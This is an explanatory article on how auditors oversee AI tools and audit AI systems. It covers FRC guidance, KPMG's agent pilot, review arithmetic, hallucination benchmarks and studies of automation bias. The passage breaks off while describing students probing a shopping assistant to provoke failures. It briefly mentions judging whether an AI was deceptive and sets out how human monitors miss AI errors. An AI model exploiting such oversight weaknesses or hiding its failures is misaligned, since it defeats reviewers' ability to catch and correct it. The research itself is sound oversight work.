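# Human Oversight of AI Systems by Auditors

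## What auditors do and where they meet AI

An audit is an independent examination of something against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The most familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but auditors also examine government spending, internal procedures and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). They use AI in their own work, for instance to read contracts or search a ledger for unusual entries, and they examine AI systems that other people build or run. Both call for human oversight, which means people monitoring, reviewing, correcting or stopping an AI system.

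### The parts of an audit

Every audit has a subject, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a reader. In an audit of company accounts, the subject is the financial statements that management prepares (the balance sheet, the income statement and the notes to them). The criterion is the standard against which the auditor judges the subject. Here it is a financial reporting framework, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards together with company law. The evidence is the information on which the auditor bases a conclusion, including accounting records, contracts, letters from banks and staff's answers to questions. The conclusion is usually an opinion on whether the statements give a true and fair view. The reader is an investor or lender who relies on the accounts but cannot inspect the books.

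The purpose of an audit is to increase the confidence of the people who use the financial statements, according to *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. Government auditing follows a similar scheme. ISSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing*, part of the international standards for national audit offices, lists three parties to an audit: the auditor, the party responsible for the subject, and the intended users.

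An audit assesses its subject only against a chosen criterion. Under the FRC standard, a clean opinion on a company's accounts gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it efficiently. Readers can easily forget this limit when the subject is an AI system. If an auditor has tested whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, a customer may take "audited" to mean that the tool picks good employees. If an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence, and a qualified opinion (one that states a reservation) would not be adequate, the FRC standard requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw where the law allows it.

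### Kinds of auditor

Financial statement auditors work for firms outside the company whose accounts they examine. One of their tasks is to read the company's contracts, find those that contain a lease, and check that the company has recorded what it owes under each.

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine and normally report to its board. An internal auditor might test whether the employer's AI policy works in practice by checking a sample of AI-drafted reports for evidence that someone reviewed each one before it went out. Such tests seem to be much needed. Klokner (2026) reported in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test it, and that internal audit often finds errors after they have reached the board, a regulator or the public.

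Public-sector auditors examine government bodies, and their mandates may be broader than those of company auditors. They check whether a ministry's accounts are right, and may also check whether it had legal authority for its spending. A typical task would be to check that a grant scheme paid only applicants who were legally entitled to a grant.

An AI auditor is any person or organisation that examines an AI system or its use. Some are accountants, while others are academics, specialist companies or journalists. The US newsroom ProPublica, for example, audited COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites that audit as revealing racial bias against defendants of colour.

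The COMPAS case also shows that AI auditing differs most from older kinds of auditing in where its criteria come from. Financial auditors take theirs from a published framework, but ProPublica's journalists had to decide for themselves what would count as bias in a risk score, and a different definition could lead to a different conclusion from the same records. Verma and colleagues describe AI auditing as a young field that lacks the standard tools and metrics of financial auditing.

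### Auditors, operators and regulators

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag claims that may be fraudulent. The caseworkers and technical staff who run the system are its operators. They see the flags every day and can overrule individual flags or switch the system off. An auditor comes from outside that team, examines how the system worked over some period, and reports the findings. The report may lead the agency to change the system, but the auditor does not run it or take over the agency's duties. Under the FRC standard for financial auditing, an audit likewise does not relieve management of its responsibilities.

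A regulator can punish those who break its rules. The FRC, for instance, sets the auditing and ethical standards for UK audit firms, monitors the quality of their work and enforces the rules. An auditor who finds a breach relies mainly on the report, although the law sometimes requires the auditor to pass a finding to an authority. An audit therefore protects people only if someone with the power to act reads the report and acts on it.

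### How sure an auditor has to be

Auditing standards require auditors to obtain reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence in the audit's conclusion. The level is not absolute because, according to the FRC standard, most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A signed contract supports a recorded sale, but someone may have forged the signature. Management's estimate of future losses may look sensible and still turn out to be wrong.

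Auditors look for material misstatements rather than every error. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or combined with other misstatements, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Both size and nature count. An error of £20,000 in the cost of office supplies would hardly matter to a company with profits of £50 million, but an undisclosed payment of the same amount to a director might. Auditors cannot determine materiality by calculation alone, because they have to judge what readers care about.

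Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which is a questioning attitude and a critical assessment of evidence, throughout the audit. Auditors need not treat everyone as a liar, and under the FRC standard they may accept a document as genuine unless there is reason to doubt it. But even auditors who have always found the managers honest must obtain persuasive evidence, and they should be uneasy when the only support for a large figure is a single, easily faked document.

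Independence is freedom from interests and relationships that could bias an auditor's judgement or appear to. Appearance matters because readers cannot tell whether an interest has affected the auditor's judgement. If the auditor owned shares in the company, a lender would have less reason to trust even an honest opinion. Fees and other business ties can pose similar threats. Independence is also difficult for organisations that audit their own AI. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard such internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

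### The audit risk model

Since some chance of error always remains, auditors need a way to reason about how much of it they can accept. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a clean opinion on something materially wrong. The usual model splits it into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, before taking the company's controls into account. It is higher for a complicated estimate than for a count of cash. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls, such as a second signature or a monthly reconciliation, neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it.

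Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Multiplying the last two gives a 40% chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement before the auditor begins testing. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, or 12.5%, so the auditor's tests must be able to catch at least seven out of eight such misstatements. If the auditor had no confidence in the company's controls and set control risk at 1, the limit would fall to 6.25%, and the auditor would need more or better evidence.

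Detection risk is the only part of audit risk that the auditor can change. Under *AS 1101*, the audit risk standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, inherent and control risk relate to the company, and the auditor only assesses them. The auditor lowers detection risk by adjusting the nature, timing and extent of the tests.

The PCAOB and FRC standards describe audit risk only as "a function of" its components and do not give a multiplication formula. *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from TSCPA, a US society of accountants, calls the risk of material misstatement the product of inherent and control risk. An inherent risk of 0.8 is a judgement expressed as a number, which nobody can measure, and the model is most useful for showing whether auditors should do more or less work when that judgement changes.

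### AI as the tool and AI as the thing audited

The model helps separate the two situations in which auditors meet AI. When AI is the auditor's tool, it affects detection risk. Auditors have traditionally relied on sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account or class of transactions. A sample can miss the one false invoice. Software that tests every invoice removes that danger, but auditors can still miss errors if the test is badly designed, the tool misreads a contract, or the company never recorded a debt. Detection risk may therefore fall by less than the number of tested items suggests.

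An AI system can be the entire subject of an audit, as COMPAS was for ProPublica, or one part of it. For example, if a company uses AI to estimate how many customers will fail to pay, errors in that system add to the risk that the accounts are wrong, so the financial auditor has to examine it. Some firms now sell this kind of examination separately. Raconteur reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were developing services to assess whether clients' AI systems perform as intended.

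An auditor who uses an AI tool operates it and has to oversee it hour by hour while relying on it. The audit firm can choose the tool, test it beforehand and restrict its use. An auditor who examines someone else's system checks, among other things, how well other people oversee it, and may see only what its owner is willing or obliged to show.

### Language models and AI agents

Much of the AI that auditors now meet relies on large language models. These programs have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. They can summarise board minutes, answer questions about a lease or draft a memo. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, with some freedom to choose them. It normally combines one or more language models with other components, such as a search engine, a calculator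 or a connection to a client's ledger. One model interprets the goal, plans the work, assigns the tasks and combines the results. A person may set the goal and then step in only at control points, where the system waits for a check or permission.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sorts the faults in a language model's output into five types: invented information ("hallucinations"), important omissions, distortions of a source's meaning, bad reasoning, and self-contradictions. Audit firms have some experience of such faults. *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes an investigation that found flaws in a large portion of the references in a KPMG publication on AI agents. In an agent, a small early error may also grow into a serious one, because each step's output becomes the next step's input.

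Some faults begin with the person who gives the instructions. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to compare each of a company's controls with set criteria and combine the results into an overall rating, but forgets to ask about weaknesses that several controls share. The tool follows the prompt exactly, and the rating may still be too favourable.

### How far auditors use AI in 2026

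AI use is widespread but mostly limited, at least in internal audit. Gartner (2026), a research company, polled 743 audit professionals at a webinar and found that they used generative AI mainly for isolated tasks, such as planning an audit or reviewing a draft. Only 30% used AI for audit testing and 12% for quality reviews. IT-Online reported from the same survey that 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way, while 38% had a strategy for it. Webinar attendees are not a random sample of the profession, so the true figures may be lower.

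The large accounting firms are moving faster. At PIA Group, a European accounting group, AI runs hundreds of quality checks on a single audit file, sometimes more than a thousand, according to its technology chief, Arno Schalck, in Nyenrode Business University's *AI in auditing* (2026). Schalck said many of those checks had previously been skipped or just ticked off.

KPMG ran a pilot in which more than 100 AI agents worked through all phases of the audit of a mid-sized listed company, alongside the conventional audit (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). Auditors had used AI for single tasks before, but not throughout a major UK audit. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. People set the objectives, supplied information from earlier audits, checked the work and signed off the results (Kobie,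 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*).

In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the results of the firm's pilot of AI agents agreed with the normal audit "in most cases". Burnet also thought the agents went deeper than the accountants in some areas. But one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, and an auditor had to intervene. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before it considers wider use.

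The pilot is good evidence that agents can carry out much of the work of an audit under supervision, but weaker evidence about the quality of that work. KPMG was judging its own system, and agreement with the conventional audit is an imperfect test because both teams could have missed the same misstatement. The largest firms have also not been well placed to judge how AI affects their ordinary audits. According to Raconteur, an FRC review found that none of the six biggest had a formal process for monitoring AI's effect on audit quality.

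## What human oversight requires

The protection from human checks in KPMG's pilot depended on what the auditors could see of the AI agents' work, how long they had to review it, and what they could change.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar definition that combines monitoring with the ability to intervene.

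Oversight has to be "deliberate", so an organisation must assign it to someone. Even assigning it may not be enough. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

### Before, during and after

People can approve an action before the system takes it. An AI agent might draft a letter asking a client's bank to confirm a balance, then wait for an auditor's approval before sending it. Approval can prevent harm, but it slows the work, and it helps only if the designers foresaw which actions would need permission.

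Monitoring takes place while the system runs. For example, a caseworker in a benefits agency might ask someone to switch the system off if the number of fraud flags suddenly doubles. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage the most consequential because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

Retrospective review covers decisions the system has already made, often through a sample. A reviewer with a month of records can see patterns that no single case would show, such as a higher rejection rate for one group. But the harm may already have happened by then, as the EDPS points out, and errors in cases outside the sample may never be corrected.

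Auditors have more time to check AI when it is their own tool. A benefits decision can affect a claimant at once, but a contract summary affects nobody until an auditor relies on it. The auditor can therefore wait for the tool to finish and then check its final output. This is output review, which the FRC calls "review". The FRC reserves "oversight" for what people do at control points, a narrower meaning than Gaube and colleagues or the EDPS give it.

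Oversight can also involve several people who work at different speeds. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer monitors whether the tool's performance declines over many scans and retrains it if necessary, and a compliance officer can order retraining in response to patient reports. An outside auditor of the hospital's system would usually work from records, as the designer does, and would also examine whether the radiologist's checks work.

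### What an overseer needs

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring staff or deciding on public benefits. According to Gaube and colleagues, this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

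Most of these requirements concern understanding and the power to intervene. To understand a system's output, the overseer first needs information about it. If a tool reports "no lease found" and cites no pages, the auditor can check the result only by reading the whole contract. The overseer must also be able to interpret the information. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, but the EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

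The power to intervene has to exist in practice as well as on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

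Overseers need enough time for each judgement. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. Organisations usually automate decisions to make them faster, so they may be reluctant to allow this time.

A competent overseer understands both the subject and the tool. An accountant may know the rules on revenue but not that a tool misreads scanned tables, while a software engineer may know about that flaw but miss the accounting error. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures. Gaube and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI may, over time, lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

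Suitable motives are the hardest of these conditions to write into a law or a job description. The EDPS wants overseers to be committed to reducing risk and to consider everyone the decision affects. An employer can easily undermine that commitment by rewarding speed or blaming staff who overrule the system and turn out to be wrong.

Meeting all these conditions makes good oversight possible but does not guarantee it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. At a minimum, a person can take over when the system fails. Spotting faulty outputs while the system appears to be working is harder, and it is harder still for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone.

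### Two people who seem to oversee

An employee who signs every output without reading it does no monitoring, and the results would be the same if the signature were automatic. This is not oversight under either definition, even if the employee has full authority to reject outputs and enough knowledge to find the errors.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor says staff had the power and understanding to overrule the system, at least in theory, and blames the failure on motives that management had shaped.

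An auditor would learn little about human oversight from reviewers' signatures. Even the rate at which people agree with a system is hard to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the recommendations were good or that officers had stopped judging for themselves. Better evidence would include the time reviewers spend on each case, the reasons they give for changing recommendations, and whether they notice errors planted as a test.

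The EDPS treats oversight as symbolic when an employee understands an error but cannot stop the system. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

This employee's case is less clear-cut than that of the employee who signs without reading, because Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case or escalating a decision as intervention. If the employee can warn a manager who can stop the system and who acts in time, the two together provide oversight, but not if nobody has to answer the warning. Outside auditors, who can only report what they find, are normally in the same position.

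### The FRC's three risks

For auditors who use AI themselves, the most detailed account of oversight comes from the FRC. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes the FRC's first guidance on AI in audit, published in June 2025, as a general overview of how auditors can adopt the technology (*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, 2026). The March 2026 guidance is for the central technical teams that build tools and methods at audit firms. The FRC called it the first of its kind from any audit regulator and said it was not a response to known failings in audit quality (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026).

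The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. One is deficient output, where the tool produces something wrong or incomplete. The cause may be the model, another component, or the material that people supply. For example, if an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, outdated facts in it could lead the tool to focus on the wrong matters.

Misuse of output occurs when a tool works correctly but a person uses the result wrongly. For example, a tool might check contracts for leases and summarise the relevant clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that the company should have recorded, such as a promise to pay for future repairs.

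A firm's methodology is non-compliant if its instructions permit an approach that falls short of auditing standards. This can happen even when the tool works and everyone follows the instructions. For example, a firm might replace detailed tests of 50 contracts with an AI tool that reads all 5,000. The tool covers more contracts, but its evidence about each one may be less conclusive than a person's test. If the firm overlooks that difference, it may drop other work that the audit still needs. Reviewing the tool's outputs would not reveal this mistake, because each output could be correct.

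### Four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output

The FRC's four mitigations for deficient output are system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Designers can split a task into smaller steps, give the model a calculator for arithmetic, or have one model criticise another's work. They can also set fixed rules, such as requiring the model to cite a source for each statement.

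Tool certification means that the firm itself tests a tool and approves it for a particular use. Approval for summarising board minutes would not cover searching for leases. Firms usually buy their language models and cannot inspect the training data, so they must rely more on testing the output. The FRC suggests testing ordinary and unusual cases as well as known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. A firm may need to certify a tool again after an update, a change of use or signs of poor performance.

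Education and governance cover when and how staff may use a tool. A firm might require auditors to choose prompts from a tested library, which limits what they can ask but makes the tool's behaviour more predictable.

Human oversight consists of reviewing outputs and checking work at control points. Designers choose the criteria that trigger a control point. An agent might pause when an intermediate result is ready, before it takes a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time. Reviewers need the right expertise, and they may form their own view of the answer to compare with the tool's.

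Stronger measures in one area can justify lighter ones in another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the firm may need less output review. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a less reliable guide to how the tool will perform, and the firm may need more review. The FRC sets no minimum for any of the four areas and leaves the balance to professional judgement.

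This flexibility makes the quality of human checks especially important. Daniel Clark, chair of ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW that it was disappointing to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph" of the FRC's guidance. The FRC mentions the problem elsewhere, including in its advice on output review and control points, but offers little help with how auditors can stay critical of a tool that is nearly always right.

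### Summarising board minutes

The FRC works through two hypothetical cases. In the simpler one, a firm builds a tool that summarises a company's board minutes, which auditors read early in an audit to learn where the accounts might be wrong.

The tool first divides the minutes into labelled passages so that every statement in the summary can cite its source. The model then summarises each meeting separately, identifies themes that emerge only over the whole period, and combines the results. Specialists write its prompts in advance and instruct it to include any matter whose relevance is in doubt. Before release, the firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but does not require perfect accuracy.

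The auditor still has to read the minutes that the AI summarizes. The summary points to the most important passages and may reveal a connection the auditor would have missed. If it conflicts with what the auditor knows about the company or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must study the cited passages more closely.

The firm in the example considered a more elaborate system that might have made this reading unnecessary. But it doubted that current models could consistently produce good enough summaries, and decided that a simple tool with a human reader would be more efficient. Because of the human reader, the firm could also accept more faults in testing.

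Oversight is strong when the auditor reads the same board minutes that the model summarized, because the auditor can then find omissions as well as false statements. It would be weaker if the auditor read the summary first and then skimmed the minutes to confirm it. The source must also be short enough to read. A year of board minutes usually is, but a large company's contracts are often too long.

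### Choosing which contracts to test

In the FRC's other case, an audit firm wants to check that a company has recorded its revenue correctly. Auditors often do this by testing a sample of contracts in detail, and the firm uses AI to choose the contracts with the greatest risk of error.

The tool divides the contracts into passages, and a language model extracts content that may indicate risk. Some indicators are simple, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract. Others require judgement, such as whether a contract contains one promise to the customer or several, which can affect when the company should record revenue. The model evaluates these with a separate prompt for each indicator. A calculator then combines the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

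The FRC gives no weights, but suppose a refund clause adds 3 points, unclear promises add 4, and the threshold for testing is 5. A contract with both features scores 7, so the auditor tests it. If the model fails to detect the unclear promises, the score falls to 3 and the contract drops out of the sample.

The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what the firm knows about the company, and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing the selected contracts, but nobody checks each classification. The model's prompts also include an instruction to refer a case to a person when it is not confident about how to extract or evaluate something. These referrals are the control points in the example, and only the model initiates them.

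Some of the tool's errors are therefore much easier to see than others. If it marks a harmless contract as risky, the auditor tests the contract, finds nothing wrong and loses some time. But auditors might never open a risky contract that the tool marks as harmless. The firm relies mainly on certification to limit such omissions, and it can lower the threshold so that more contracts enter the sample. Testing a few randomly chosen contracts from below the threshold would be a more direct check, but the FRC's example does not mention this.

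### Why an imperfect tool may be acceptable

The FRC justifies this arrangement by its effect on audit risk. In its view, a firm may accept a higher risk of deficient output if the resulting audit risk is still lower than with the alternative procedures. For example, a tool that sometimes errs may be better than a careful person who can examine only a few contracts.

Suppose that one contract hides a material error. With the old method, the auditor's sample includes that contract 60% of the time, and a detailed test then reveals the error 90% of the time, so the chance of finding it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The new tool would select the contract 90% of the time if it read every contract correctly. But it misreads one contract in ten and doesn't select those it misreads, which lowers the chance of selection to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. After the detailed test, the chance of finding the error is 0.81 × 0.9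 = 73%. With these figures, the old method would be better only if the tool misread more than a third of contracts.

An audit can improve on the old method and still not be good enough. The auditor in the earlier audit risk model example could accept a detection risk of at most 12.5%. To lower the risk from 27% to that level, other procedures would have to catch more than half of the errors that the contract test missed. The FRC's imaginary firm reasons similarly. It works out how much assurance it needs about revenue, allows for what other procedures will provide, and sets the tool's threshold to supply the rest.

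The argument is sound as long as the firm knows roughly how well both methods work, but it may not. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to quantify how persuasive AI-based evidence is compared with traditional evidence. The firm therefore has to rely on judgement, and if it has paid for a tool, it has a reason to judge that tool favourably.

Averages can also conceal a concentration of errors. A tired auditor may overlook a refund clause in one contract, but a model that does not recognise a certain wording may miss every refund clause that uses it, across all clients. The average audit could improve while audits of companies that use this wording get worse. Firms can reduce this risk by testing the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, as in the FRC's example, though they can test only the variations they think of.

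### Whether a model knows when to ask for help

The contract case also depends on the model referring difficult judgements to a person. The EDPS lists the belief that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations as a flawed assumption about oversight. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand over. The FRC's hypothetical firm has built one in, and it uses deliberately ambiguous cases to test whether the model refers them. But referral helps only if the model registers high uncertainty in the cases it would get wrong.

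Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures something close to this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of how much models know and whether they recognise the gaps in their knowledge. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis. Models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

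hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If it answers 60% of the remaining 30 incorrectly, it gives 18 wrong answers. If that rate is 4%, it gives about one wrong answer and declines or partly answers the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

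| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | October 2026 | 4% |

According to Artificial Analysis, only one model answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. A firm that chose a model only for its number of correct answers could therefore end up with one that often guesses instead of declining to answer.

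These rates do not predict how often a contract tool would fail to refer a doubtful case. The test requires models to answer factual questions from memory, whereas the tool can read the contract and has instructions to refer doubtful cases. The Decision Index, another set of tests from Artificial Analysis, is somewhat closer to the tool's work because it includes decisions about receipts and invoices, and multiple-choice questions that a model may decline. An audit firm would still need results for its own tool on contracts like its clients'.

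The firm could get them during certification by running the tool on contracts for which experts have already agreed on the right answers. Suppose the tool has difficulty with 40 clauses, refers 30 of them to a person and misreads the other 10 without flagging them. Those 10 errors matter most for the audit, because a rule that applies only when the tool reports uncertainty will never catch them. Control points that do not depend on the tool reporting uncertainty, such as a check of every hundredth contract, would catch some.

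Such results may not last. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, according to Artificial Analysis, so changing a setting alone might affect how often a tool asks for help. Large firms can repeat their tests after a change. But Clark told ICAEW that most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products, and Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, said that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the FRC's guidance assumes. If a vendor replaces the model inside its product, a small firm may have nobody to test whether the new one still asks for help.

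## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A firm that cannot test its AI tools thoroughly has to rely more on the people who review the output. How much these reviewers protect the firm depends on how many of the tools' errors they correct and how many correct results they wrongly change.

### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can cause two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An auditor makes an error of commission by copying a wrong end date from an AI summary of a lease, and an error of omission by never looking for leases because the tool listed none.

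Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount sound advice because it comes from a machine. Suppose an audit firm's software values a client's patent at £3 million less than the client does. An auditor who would take that figure seriously from a colleague but dismisses it from the software may leave an overstatement in the accounts. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts, but attitudes depend on context, and people sometimes follow an algorithm more readily than a person who gives the same advice.

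### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, and wrongly changes a share f of the right outputs. The error rate after review is then

e − c·e + f·(1 − e)

Review therefore reduces errors only if c·e > f·(1 − e). Automation bias makes c too low, and algorithm aversion makes f too high.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, and a careful reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the right answers. If the tool errs 5% of the time, the reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 errors and adds 19, which reduces the total to 39. If the tool errs 1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 6 of its 10 errors but adds about 20, which raises the total to about 24. Review adds more errors than it removes when the tool's error rate is below f ÷ (c + f), where c is the share of errors corrected and f is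 the share of right answers wrongly changed. In this example, that threshold is about 3.2%.

The table compares this reviewer with two others.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected (c) | Right outputs changed (f) | Errors per 1,000 if the tool errs at 5% | Errors per 1,000 if the tool errs at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 | 10 |
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 39 | 24 |
| Too trusting | 10% | 0% | 45 | 9 |
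| Too distrustful | 90% | 10% | 100 | 100 |

The distrustful reviewer catches the most errors but also does the most damage. With the very reliable tool, the trusting reviewer gets the best result, but only because the tool makes few errors. Reviewers rarely know the tool's error rate on the work they are checking, so they cannot choose the right amount of trust.

The calculation assumes that every correction is right and that c and f stay the same whatever the tool's error rate. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who have seen a long run of right answers may look less closely. If the careful reviewer's c fell to 30%, review would raise the number of errors from 50 to 54 even with the less reliable tool.

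It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. In the 1% case, review would still be worthwhile if each of the tool's errors did more than 3.3 times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds. That is plausible when the tool misses leases and the reviewer only adds a few contracts that need no further work, but less plausible when the reviewer deletes real leases from the list.

Human review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) accounted for reviewing time in an experiment in which one AI model checked another's drafts. It counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%. An audit firm could do the same calculation for its own staff, but it would need to know how many errors they catch.

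### How many errors people catch

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resemble an AI auditor's work, such as deciding whether an AI system was being deceptive or whether its plan was unsafe. When three people answered each question without AI help, their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, while Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time.

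The people and the model often failed on different questions. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, which is c·e in the inequality, and the reverse happened on 15.5%, which is f·(1 − e). Always replacing the model's answer with the human's would therefore have raised the error rate from 34.7% to 37.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, but the automatic methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two answers did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

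Other participants saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right. A firm that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the model's errors. Since the comparison was observational, the AI's help may not explain the whole difference.

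Experts might do better than the participants Shi and colleagues recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without such evidence, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Five of the other nine used online workers, who had little stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly.

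Experience helped radiologists catch AI errors in one experiment, but even very experienced radiologists misread most mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

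Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. While the AI was 90% accurate, the participants who used it were right only 81% of the time, so their review reduced accuracy, as the inequality predicts for a reliable tool. Even if they corrected none of the AI's errors, they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its right answers.

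As the AI got worse, the participants outperformed it, and they were still right 58% of the time when it was always wrong. But they would have done better without the AI. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the decline, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system. They could correct individual errors without realising that the system was failing, but an overseer may need to realise this to stop it.

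### Students who audited a shopping assistant

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied people who used AI to audit another AI system. The 71 auditors were students in one course at a US university, and most had no experience auditing AI. They sent messages, or probes, to an AI shopping assistant to provoke failures such as invented product details or unsafe advice. Each student spent 12 minutes on the task without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first.

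In the assisted session, one AI agent suggested probes, which students could use, edit or ignore. Another, the Detector, read the finished conversation and identified the type of failure, where it occurred and how serious it was. A third drafted a report for students to edit and submit.

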